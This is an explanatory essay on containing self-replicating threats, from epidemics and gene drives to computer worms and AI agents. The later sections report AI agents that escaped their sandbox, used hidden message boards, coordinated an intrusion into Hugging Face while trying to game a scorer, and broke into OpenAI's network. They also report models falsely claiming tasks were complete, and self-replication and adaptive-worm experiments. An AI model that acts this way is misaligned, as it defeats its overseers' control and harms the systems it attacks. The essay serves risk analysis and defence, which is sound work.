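SARS spread internationally in early 2003 and killed about 800 people before health workers contained it that summer. The amount of virus in patients peaked between five and ten days after they fell ill, and investigators had confirmed no case of transmission from a person without symptoms, so hospitals had several days to isolate a patient. In Hong Kong many patients still reached hospital two or more days after falling ill, but the delays shortened as public announcements urged people to report symptoms early. Fraser and colleagues attributed the containment both to these measures and to the virus itself, which was only moderately infectious and caused symptoms early enough for patients to be isolated.

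COVID-19 is much harder to contain by isolating people who have symptoms. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* estimates that 62 per cent of transmission, with a range of 50 to 92 per cent, does not come from people with symptoms. At 62 per cent, perfect isolation of people with symptoms would work only if R0 were below about 1.6. Most early estimates of R0 were between 2 and 3, so even if every patient had been isolated as soon as symptoms began, each would have infected between 1.2 and 1.9 others on average. *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch* suggests that SARS may have been so much easier to control because patients tended to develop symptoms before they became infectious, whereas COVID-19 patients tended to develop them afterwards.

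Some countries stopped the virus anyway. New Zealand ended its first outbreak in 2020 by closing its border and ordering people to stay at home, which reduced transmission from people who did not know they were infected. Isolating the sick is not enough unless θ < 1/R0, and measures that affect everyone cost far more and are hard to keep up.

θ also changes during an epidemic, so estimates of it need careful reading. Suppose people infect 0.9 others before they have symptoms and 2.1 afterwards, so that R is 3 and θ is 30 per cent. If isolation then halves the later infections, R falls to 1.95 and θ rises to 46 per cent, although the virus is the same and the situation has improved. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* therefore warns against using θ alone to judge whether people can control an outbreak. Multiplying θ by R at the same moment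 avoids the problem, because the product stays at 0.9.

### Barriers built into an organism

People who engineer organisms can build in limits before the organism exists, which nobody can do with a natural virus. Biologists discussed how to do this at a meeting of about 140 people at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Researchers had recently learned to move genes between species, and some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and cause disease. The participants agreed that most of the work could continue if the containment matched the estimated risk. They wanted physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and laboratories kept at low pressure so that air doesn't flow out. They also wanted biological barriers, including bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought the barriers of the time were inadequate for the most dangerous experiments.

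The US National Institutes of Health set a numerical standard for the biological barriers in its 1976 guidelines. For one class of weakened bacteria, at most one cell in 100 million was to preserve the engineered DNA outside laboratory conditions. A millilitre of dense culture can contain a billion bacteria, so the standard permitted about ten of them to do so.

In 2015 two groups, led by George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale, reported much stronger barriers. They altered the genetic code of the gut bacterium *E. coli* so that it could not make certain essential proteins without an amino acid that does not occur in nature. Earlier bacteria that depended on a natural nutrient could sometimes find it in the environment or obtain the missing gene from other bacteria. Neither group found any escapees from its most secure strains. Church's group could have detected an escape rate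 as low as about two cells in a trillion, several thousand times lower than the 1976 standard allows.

Like the cosmic-ray record, the absence of escapees only sets an upper limit on their frequency, in this case about seven in a trillion cells with 95 per cent confidence. An industrial tank of 100,000 litres can hold about 10¹⁷ bacteria. At a rate of one in a trillion, it would contain 100,000 escapees.

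The escape rate determines how many cells get past the barrier, but whether their descendants multiply outside it depends on k. Most laboratory strains compete poorly with wild bacteria, so k is probably below 1 and a few escapees will die out. If k were above 1, each escapee could start the process.

### Gene drives

Some engineered genes are meant to spread through a wild population. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an animal's offspring. Researchers hope to use gene drives to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria or to remove invasive pests.

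An animal normally has two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and passes each copy to about half its offspring. In a population of constant size, each copy therefore leaves one copy in the next generation on average, so k equals 1. *Global Governing Bodies* describes a gene drive that uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, to cut the ordinary version of the gene. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it. The animal then has two copies of the drive and passes one to nearly all its offspring, instead of about half.

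Let d be the probability that an animal that inherited one copy of the drive passes it on, and s the fraction by which the drive reduces the number of its offspring. While the drive is rare,

k = 2d × (1 − s).

If d is 0.95 and the drive does no harm, k is 1.9. The drive can still spread if its carriers have up to 47 per cent fewer offspring, so natural selection may be too weak to stop it. If animals mate at random, a perfect, harmless drive that starts in 1 per cent of the population's gene copies reaches 92 per cent in eight generations. For an insect with a generation time of three weeks, that takes less than six months.

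Evolved resistance is one natural limit on gene drives. A cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the drive, which can leave a changed sequence that the drive no longer recognises. Animals with this sequence are resistant, and if the drive makes its carriers less likely to survive or reproduce, resistant animals gradually become more common. In *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018) used models based on published experiments to test whether resistance would prevent drives from invading wild populations efficiently, as some researchers had concluded. Resistance did keep drives from taking over large populations completely, but even the least effective drive reported was still likely to be highly invasive, spreading widely before resistance stopped it.

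This makes small field trials risky. Hartfield and Alizon's formula for chance extinction fits gene drives only roughly, but it implies that a drive with a k of 1.9 would die out from ten carriers only about once in 600 attempts. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, considered the danger of accidental spread from New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, possums and stoats by 2050. New Zealand's possums are an invasive pest, but the species is native to Australia, and a single stowaway could carry the drive there.

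Researchers have proposed gene drives that limit their own spread. In a daisy-chain drive, each engineered element causes the next one to spread. Nothing drives the first element, so it passes to only half of the offspring, and it gradually disappears from the population because it makes the animals that carry it less fit. The second element then has nothing driving it and disappears too, and so on down the chain.

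A threshold-dependent drive spreads only if it is already common. In one version, animals with one copy have fewer surviving offspring than animals with two copies or none. When the drive is rare, its carriers mostly mate with ordinary animals and their descendants do badly, so k is below 1. Once the drive passes a certain frequency, the ordinary gene is at a disadvantage instead. In an epidemic, by contrast, k is highest when almost nobody has had the disease. A few infected animals that reached another population would therefore start an epidemic there, but a few carriers of a threshold-dependent drive would not start the drive. *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems* (Champer, Kim and colleagues, 2020) models several designs with such thresholds and contrasts them with standard drives, which have no mechanism to confine them to one population. People have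 to release many more animals to start a threshold-dependent drive than to start a standard one.

Researchers have proposed reversal drives that overwrite an earlier gene drive, and immunising drives that protect a population in advance. *Gene drives as a new quality in GMO releases* argues that a reversal drive would replace the population, leaving the CRISPR system in its genes permanently. It would remove the unwanted trait without restoring the original animals. It would also have to reach everywhere the first drive had spread, at a speed limited by the same generation time, and it could not bring back a population that had already died out. A threshold-dependent drive is easier to undo, because people could release enough ordinary animals to bring its frequency below the threshold, and it would then decline by itself.

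### Mirror life

Many biological molecules have left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists included some who had long hoped to make such bacteria themselves, and most of the group had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells before she came to fear irreversible harm, according to Scientific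 American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

They are concerned because the usual limits on bacteria depend on the shape of molecules. Immune systems recognise many invaders by shape, and experiments show that mirror proteins resist the cutting that normally prepares proteins for display to immune cells. Mirror proteins also do not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries and the lining of the gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply unchecked in people and in many animals and plants. Outside the body, viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them, and many predators might be unable to digest them.

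Most food would have the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues accept that this would be a disadvantage, but point out that some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough in many environments to support growth. They do not estimate k, and nobody could measure it without creating the organism they want to prevent. They say they "cannot rule out" an invasion of many ecosystems that kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

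They considered each kind of containment and found none sufficient. Mirror bacteria could be built to depend on an artificial nutrient, but evolution or human error could defeat that safeguard. Adding several such dependences would reduce the chance of escape but not eliminate it. Church and Isaacs, whose groups had made the most secure bacteria with such a dependence in 2015, were among the signatories. Physical barriers would not be enough either, because accidents happen even in high-security laboratories. Once mirror bacteria were spreading in the wild, mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect particular places, but nobody could deploy them across all the world's ecosystems, and the bacteria would keep evolving.

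They also distinguished safety from security. A bacterium might be safe in the hands of its makers, but someone else could remove its safeguards or use the published methods to make a version without any. An escape rate cannot measure this risk, because it applies only when everyone is trying to contain the organism.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* uses g for the probability that a catastrophe becomes global. The warning is that g might be close to 1 for mirror bacteria that can live in the wild, in which case most of the effort should go into prevention. Adamala and colleagues wanted prevention to begin well before anyone had a living mirror cell. They recommended that funders not support work aimed at mirror bacteria and that governments consider controls on some of the technologies that would make them possible. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce and may be useful as long-lasting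 drugs, so the group proposed no new restrictions on most research into them. They saw little benefit in mirror bacteria that chemists could not obtain in other ways, so preventing their creation would mean giving up unusually little.

The evidence is indirect, because tests on mirror proteins do not show how a whole immune system would respond to a living mirror bacterium. An immune system that fails to recognise some molecules might still control the infection. This uncertainty is a reason for research, some of which could use isolated mirror molecules, but it does not strengthen the case for making the organism. Science would lose a few possible uses if the warning proved mistaken, but wrongly judging the organism safe could be impossible to correct. Adamala and colleagues invited other scientists to look for errors and said that compelling evidence of safety would change their recommendation.

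Opinions also differ on how soon mirror life could be created. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the signatories, called it "probably quite some ways" off, and estimates ranged from 10 to 50 years. Two other signatories, writing for Think Global Health, gave 10 to 30 years. Discussion of mirror life continued in February 2025 at an Asilomar meeting marking the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and that June at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, members of the group have founded a charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to support further work on the subject.

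### Grey goo

A machine that copies itself could spread like a bacterium. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler described this danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the construction of machines from individual atoms and molecules. He imagined a device of about a billion atoms that could copy itself in a thousand seconds (roughly 17 minutes). As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts, one device working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. If every copy also made copies, there would be about 69 billion devices (2³⁶) after the same ten hours.

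Drexler feared that tough devices of this kind could outcompete real bacteria and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this the grey goo problem. He added that such devices could be impossible to stop, at least if people made no preparations.

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) estimates the physical limits that growth this fast would soon meet. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's word for the consumption of the living environment. He estimated that a replicator able to feed on living matter would need at least 70 million atoms and perhaps 100 seconds to copy itself. With unlimited food and no heat to get rid of, the descendants of one replicator could convert the world's living matter into copies of themselves in about two hours. But replicators drifting on the wind at ten metres per second would need almost a month to cover the Earth from one place.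 They would also depend on living matter for energy, because ordinary rock contains far too little to run them.

Heat is the stronger limit. Building a kilogram of replicators would probably release about 100 million joules, and the Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space. Faster copying would release heat faster, and the surface would have to get hotter to radiate it away. Freitas calculated how long the last doubling would have to take to keep the surface below a given temperature, using a simplified model in which the Earth starts at about 8°C.

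| Average surface temperature | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 12°C | about 19 months |
| 27°C | about 4 months |
| 47°C | about 6 weeks |
| 100°C | about 12 days |

He concluded that replicators which warmed the Earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. This figure is approximate and depends on two simplifications that roughly cancel. It covers only the last doubling, which by his rule takes about half of the period in which heat limits growth, and it assigns that doubling the energy needed to convert all living matter instead of half.

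The heat limit slows the process but does not stop it. At an average of 27°C, heat would begin to restrict growth when the replicators made up 0.001 per cent of all living matter. The remaining 17 or so doublings would then take about seven months, compared with less than half an hour at full speed. Freitas wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots during this time. Replicators slow enough to avoid detection by their heat would need many years. If they consumed less than 0.4 to 10 per cent of living matter a year, new growth might replace what they consumed.

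The result depends heavily on the machines being inefficient. If building a kilogram released a thousand times less heat, all the times in the table would be a thousand times shorter, and the last doubling at 100°C would take about 17 minutes. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, and he pointed out that plants, after billions of years of evolution, still use about 38 million joules to fix a kilogram of carbon. This is good evidence that the first such machines would be inefficient, but it doesn't show that physics rules out better ones.

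One of Freitas's own scenarios also fits poorly with his conclusion that vigilant monitoring would give early warning. He imagined airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. Their exponential growth would end once they shaded one another, but by then they would be blocking sunlight from everything else. If people first noticed them when they dimmed the Sun by 1 per cent, the sky would be dark about three and a half hours later. Sensitive dust monitors might find them sooner. Freitas proposed keeping 88 kilograms of defensive nanorobots ready at each of a million sites, from which they could sweep the replicators out of the atmosphere with fine nets in about a day. These robots would not copy themselves, but nobody can build either them or the replicators. He also recommended an immediate international moratorium on experiments with self-copying machines that can forage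 for themselves.

The computer scientist Bill Joy, who brought these fears to a wide audience in *Wired* in April 2000, thought a worldwide shield against replicators would itself be extremely dangerous because it might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. Freitas and Ralph Merkle later defended the idea in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, writing that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take considerable effort to develop and deploy.

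By 2004 Drexler thought the fear of grey goo was distracting people from more serious questions about nanotechnology. *You have been 'grey gooed'* (Drexler, 2004) summarises the main point of "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", a paper he had just published with Chris Phoenix, which is that machines that do not copy themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to manufacture things from molecules. A factory can make products, including parts for more factories, even if none of its machines can feed and reproduce in the wild. Phoenix and Drexler did not claim that runaway replicators were physically impossible, but they thought somebody would have to build them on purpose, with great difficulty. An accident in a factory without self-copying machines could be harmful, but it would not start a self-sustaining process, because the k of the machines outside the factory would be zero.

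## Software that copies itself, from worms to AI agents

Nobody has built the self-copying machines that Drexler described, but people have written self-copying programs for decades. In 1982 two researchers at Xerox introduced the name "worm" for harmless programs that spread through a local network to do maintenance on its computers. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that broke into other people's computers through flaws in their software. It could infect the same machine repeatedly, and the extra copies slowed many computers to a standstill. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reports that the worm infected several thousand machines and disrupted communication across the Internet.

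Researchers recorded the network traffic of later worms, so there are good measurements of how fast they spread and how fast people reacted.

### Slammer

On 25 January 2003 a worm called Slammer began to spread among computers running Microsoft database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines. Reaching that number from a single machine requires about 16 doublings, which would take less than two and a half minutes at the initial rate. Growth slowed after about three minutes, but the worm still reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

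Slammer was fast because the whole worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. An infected machine sent this packet to random addresses, on average about 4,000 a second, without waiting for replies. Code Red, an earlier worm that infected about 359,000 machines in July 2001, had to wait for an answer from each address before it could send itself, and the number of machines it had infected doubled every 37 minutes.

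Network capacity limited Slammer's growth. After three minutes its copies were probing 55 million addresses a second and competing for the same connections. The worm contained no instructions to damage anything, so most of the harm came from this congestion, which led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service.

Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw months earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Within an hour of the outbreak, many network operators were blocking the worm's packets, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few people needed. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because Slammer had already infected nearly every vulnerable machine. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) points out that a more sophisticated worm might have stopped probing then and stayed on the machines unnoticed, ready to do harm later.

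### How fast and how widely defences have to act

*Internet Quarantine* examines what it would take to contain a worm once it is spreading. Its simulations use a standard model of epidemics,

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i),

where i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected and β is the rate at which an infected machine finds vulnerable ones. For a worm that probes addresses at random, β = r × N / 2³². Here r is the number of probes per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² is the number of possible addresses, about 4.3 billion. The simulated worm resembled Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second, so each infected machine found a new victim about every 20 minutes. This makes it faster than the real Code Red, since it would double about every 14 minutes.

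Blacklisting, one of two defences that Moore and colleagues compared, blocks all traffic from a machine once someone has detected that it is infected. If detecting and blocking a machine takes R minutes, the machine first infects an average of R/20 others. This average is k, so the worm should die out if R is less than 20, which makes k less than 1. In the simulations, any reaction time below 20 minutes kept the infection to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines or less.

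Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. Detecting one copy is enough to stop all of them, so defenders had two hours to respond instead of the 20 minutes they had with blacklisting. But this only works if the copies look alike. If a worm rewrote itself for every victim, defenders would need a new description of each copy, and filtering would be no better than blacklisting.

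These results assume that every machine on the Internet receives the protection at the same moment. Even so, a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second would leave only two minutes to start filtering. Slammer was nearly that aggressive. Its 4,000 probes a second among 75,000 vulnerable machines were equivalent to about 830 a second among the simulated worm's 360,000.

Moore and colleagues then tested defences that covered only part of the Internet, using the locations of 338,652 machines that Code Red had infected. When three quarters of networks filtered traffic at their own borders, with a reaction time of two hours, the worm still reached more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. Filtering by the 40 best-connected Internet providers kept it below 5 per cent, because most traffic passes through their networks. The 100 best-connected providers together covered 99.7 per cent of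 the paths between networks, but a faster worm, sending 100 probes a second, still reached at least 18 per cent of vulnerable machines however quickly the filters reacted. Infected machines kept probing, and the worm could keep spreading through the few open paths.

Researchers preferred automatic containment because the alternatives were too slow or too unreliable. They expected software to go on having flaws, so they did not think prevention alone would be enough. Treating infected machines meant writing and installing updates, which took days at best. During the Code Red outbreak, most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and thousands had still not done so after six weeks. Filtering can start sooner because recognising a worm's traffic is much easier than understanding the flaw it uses, and it does not need every computer owner's cooperation. But automatic filters can also block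 legitimate traffic. If Slammer had used the same channel as ordinary web pages, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm.

### WannaCry and Conficker

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals had to turn patients away. Before doing anything else, each new copy tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address in the worm's code and registered it, hoping to track the infection. He did not know that this would make most new copies shut down. Within hours of the outbreak, it brought k, the average number of new infections each infection caused, below 1.

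The defenders were lucky that WannaCry contained an off switch and that somebody used it so soon. Files the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted. Computers without Microsoft's fix stayed vulnerable, and versions of the worm without the switch soon appeared.

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. Its copies regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions from whoever had written it. Security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed a group to register or block these addresses before the worm's creators could use them. A later version chose from 50,000 new addresses a day, and to keep up the group had to coordinate with authorities in more than a hundred countries and territories. This largely prevented the creators from using the infected machines, but it did not remove the worm. Six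 years later about a million computers were still infected, and many of their owners presumably did not know.

Defenders thus contained what Conficker could do without eliminating its copies. This was acceptable because a copy without instructions was nearly harmless. The same outcome would be less reassuring with a program that could decide for itself what to do next.

### What an AI system would need in order to spread

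A language model can act as an agent if developers give it software for running commands and using other computers. To copy itself, such an agent needs its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that the model uses to run. It also needs powerful enough computers, money to rent them unless it breaks into them, and a way to survive attempts to remove it.

In November 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, described how this might lead to catastrophe. In their scenario, which they called rogue replication, a model leaves its developer's control, perhaps through theft or escape. Its copies earn money, for instance through online fraud, and spend it on more computers. They spread out and hide so that the authorities cannot shut them all down, and eventually become numerous enough to cause large-scale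 harm. Clymer and colleagues found no decisive barrier to any of these steps, but they were reasoning about future systems, and the scenario requires every step to succeed. In August 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe in this way.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began to measure the separate abilities with *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations of whether a model can obtain weights, obtain money or computing power, start copies on new machines, and keep them running. AISI ran the tests in isolated environments, with simulated versions of services such as payment processors. On 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. That number fell to 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. Models were good at renting computers but never passed a simulated identity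 check of the kind banks use. They also had trouble setting up copies that would keep running.

AISI has since reported rapid progress. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI still judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. They remained weakest at the later stages and would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing.

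Success rates on separate tasks can overstate or understate a model's ability to spread. Suppose copying takes four steps and a model succeeds at each one 60 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes all four in only 13 per cent of attempts. But if each copy can make ten attempts before someone removes it, it produces 1.3 new copies on average, so k is above 1. A low success rate therefore stops the spread only if failed attempts limit how many more a copy can make, for example by alerting defenders.

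The results may also understate what the models could do. AISI found that some models refused a task after identifying the environment as simulated, or reported a task as complete when they had done nothing. The tests are most useful as a safety argument when a model fails them, because a model that cannot perform the separate tasks probably cannot copy itself across the Internet. A model that can perform them all may still be unable to combine them.

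Other tests in 2025 examined whether agents copy themselves without being told to. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), at least one model copied itself in every trial and used far more computing power than it needed. Models that reasoned before acting did this less. Forbidding agents to use the extra computing power stopped one model completely but had less effect on others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that larger models within a family were more likely to copy themselves excessively. Models from Meta's Llama family generally made three copies or fewer, while several from Alibaba's Qwen family fell below the report's proposed warning level for safety scores. These tests are weak evidence about rogue replication, because an agent that makes too many copies on computers it is allowed to use has not escaped.

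AISI suggested in 2025 that a lack of ability rather than motivation might have kept models from replicating on their own. 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026) recounts how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. These break-ins make a lack of motivation look even less dependable as a barrier.

### Complete copying in the laboratory

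Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could start a working copy of themselves without human help. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, objected that such experiments often did not test whether the copies could persist. In its own tests, models struggled to keep track of earlier work and coordinate with other agents.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested whether AI agents could carry out the whole process of copying themselves. Each agent had to break into another computer, install a model there and start a working copy of itself, which could then attack the next computer. The smaller of two Qwen models succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts and the larger in 6 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*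 reports that the best rate a year earlier was 6 per cent.

The highest figure is for Claude, which installed Qwen's weights because it had no access to its own, so it is not a rate of self-replication. The resulting Qwen agent would be much less likely than Claude to succeed at the next step. The Qwen models did copy themselves. Antena 3's *Autoreplicarea inteligenței artificiale nu mai e SF* reports that in one run, the smaller model spread through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. That is between 40 and 55 minutes per copy, depending on whether the run produced four copies or three. The researchers then stopped the run while the last copy was still working.

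Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weakly defended as those in the experiment, and Palisade presents the result as an upper limit. Real agents would have to find suitable computers themselves, whereas Palisade told its agents which ones to attack.

Huang and Papernot (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe a worm that uses a language model to devise a separate attack for each computer it reaches. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. In fifteen seven-day experiments on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm spread to an average of about 20, and the longest chain of infection had seven generations. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws disclosed after the model's training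 data ended. The researchers deliberately made the network vulnerable and did not try to make the worm hard to detect.

Huang and Papernot's worm changes part of METR's scenario. It runs on the computers it breaks into, so it does not need to earn money, and each new infection costs the attacker nothing. Its model is freely downloadable, so nobody has to steal the weights. A company can cut off an agent that depends on its servers, but it cannot cut off a model running on hijacked computers.

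A security expert said in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet spread a worm with its own language model in the real world.

### Size, hardware and adaptation

A model with 27 billion parameters, like the smaller Qwen, takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That is more than 100 million times the size of Slammer, and sending it over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes over an hour. The most capable models are larger. An expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently feasibly replicate itself, because it would need so many resources. Live Science also reports that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably attract attention.

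Scarce hardware also reduces the number of computers that can host a copy. In the model from *Internet Quarantine*, halving the number of vulnerable machines halves the worm's infection rate, β, and the worm runs out of targets after fewer infections. But not every infected machine has to run the AI model. Huang and Papernot's worm could use a few powerful computers to direct copies on weaker ones.

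Anthropic researchers published evidence in October 2026 that hardware may be less of a barrier than it seems. 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* reports that they ran a small model across 15 Android television boxes costing about 55 dollars each, or roughly 800 dollars in all. In another test, a stronger model spread a small one to all eight target devices in four out of five attempts. The researchers had removed some of the devices' protections, and the small models still made mistakes when they tried to carry out the whole process themselves. Anthropic expected small models to match the stronger one by the end of 2026, but said that no fully autonomous replicator existed yet.

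Such devices are plentiful. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked machines that Anthropic used for comparison, contained more than two million devices, mostly Android boxes. At 15 devices per copy, a network that size could hold about 130,000 copies.

An AI system's ability to adapt most weakens the defences that worked best against worms. Content filtering gave defenders six times as long to react as blacklisting did, because all copies of Code Red looked alike. Much of this advantage disappears if a worm generates a new attack for each machine, and it may respond to a fixed flaw by trying another. Its copies could also improve with experience. When Anthropic's researchers gave new copies the records of earlier attempts, the copies' success rate rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent. An AI system's k could therefore rise for a while as it learns, whereas an ordinary worm's k falls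 as it runs out of machines to infect.

Some defences work without recognising the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that dividing a network into separate parts, isolating infected machines and cancelling stolen passwords all block an adaptive worm. Anything that spreads by copying a large model also has to move a lot of data, which defenders can look for even if every attack is different.

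### How soon people would have to remove the copies

The reasoning about blacklisting applies to any program that copies itself at a steady average rate. If a copy takes time T to produce another and runs for time L before someone stops it, it produces k = L/T copies on average. While there are plenty of targets and nobody removes copies, the number of copies doubles every 0.69 × T. The last column of the table gives T, the average time within which people would have to stop each copy to bring k below 1.

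| Program | Doubling time | Time for 16 doublings | Longest average life of a copy if the spread is to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer, as measured | 8.5 seconds | about 2 minutes | about 12 seconds |
| Code Red, as measured | 37 minutes | about 10 hours | about 53 minutes |
| AI agents in Palisade's simulator | about 53 minutes | about 14 hours | about 76 minutes |
| AI on home devices, if doubling takes 3 days | 3 days | 48 days | about 4 days |

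The three-day doubling time in the last row is an assumption, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* reports that Anthropic expected a doubling time of "days". At that speed, people would have time that they did not have with Slammer to notice the spread, study it and agree on a response.

They would still have to reach the infected devices. Few people monitor their television box for intruders, and many cheap devices never receive updates. If copies survived for an average of sixteen days, the time it took most owners to deal with Code Red's flaw, k would be about 3.7. Anthropic's researchers advised making devices harder to infect but also preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay". They thought device makers and Internet providers would have to work together to fight the replicators. Providers can cut off an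 infected device without waiting for its owner, but only if they can tell it is infected.

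## Stopping an AI system already outside its operators' control

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers while the companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. Neither company reported that an agent had copied itself, so these cases were easier to end than an outbreak of self-replicating AI would be. Even so, the break-ins were over before either company knew about them.

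### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. The agents that attacked it were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

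The events that led to the attack began two months earlier, on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a service that supplied software packages. The service gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had also gained forbidden access to the internet, and around that time one of OpenAI's teams noticed both the access and the messages. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and to the message board, but the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

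On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it failed. OpenAI took the service offline the next day, withdrew the agents' access and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board. The people leading the response did not know how important the board had become. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had internet access and a new message board.

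METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already worked out the hidden text for their tasks, but believed that the test's scorer would also check how they had found it. They hoped to learn how to fool this check at Hugging Face, though OpenAI had apparently never included one. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July, and by the afternoon nearly all the agents then active on the board had joined in.

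At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down, but does not know which one. The shutdown is unlikely to have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the last of about 17,600 recorded actions at 14:14 UTC that day, four and a half days after the first.

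Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research network. Their activity set off an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised the two cases were connected.

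OpenAI then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 file stores they had used for messages. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible. They later found one more version in use and stopped it on 29 July. Finding every running copy took more than a week, although all of them were on the company's own computers.

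### Three break-ins in Anthropic's tests

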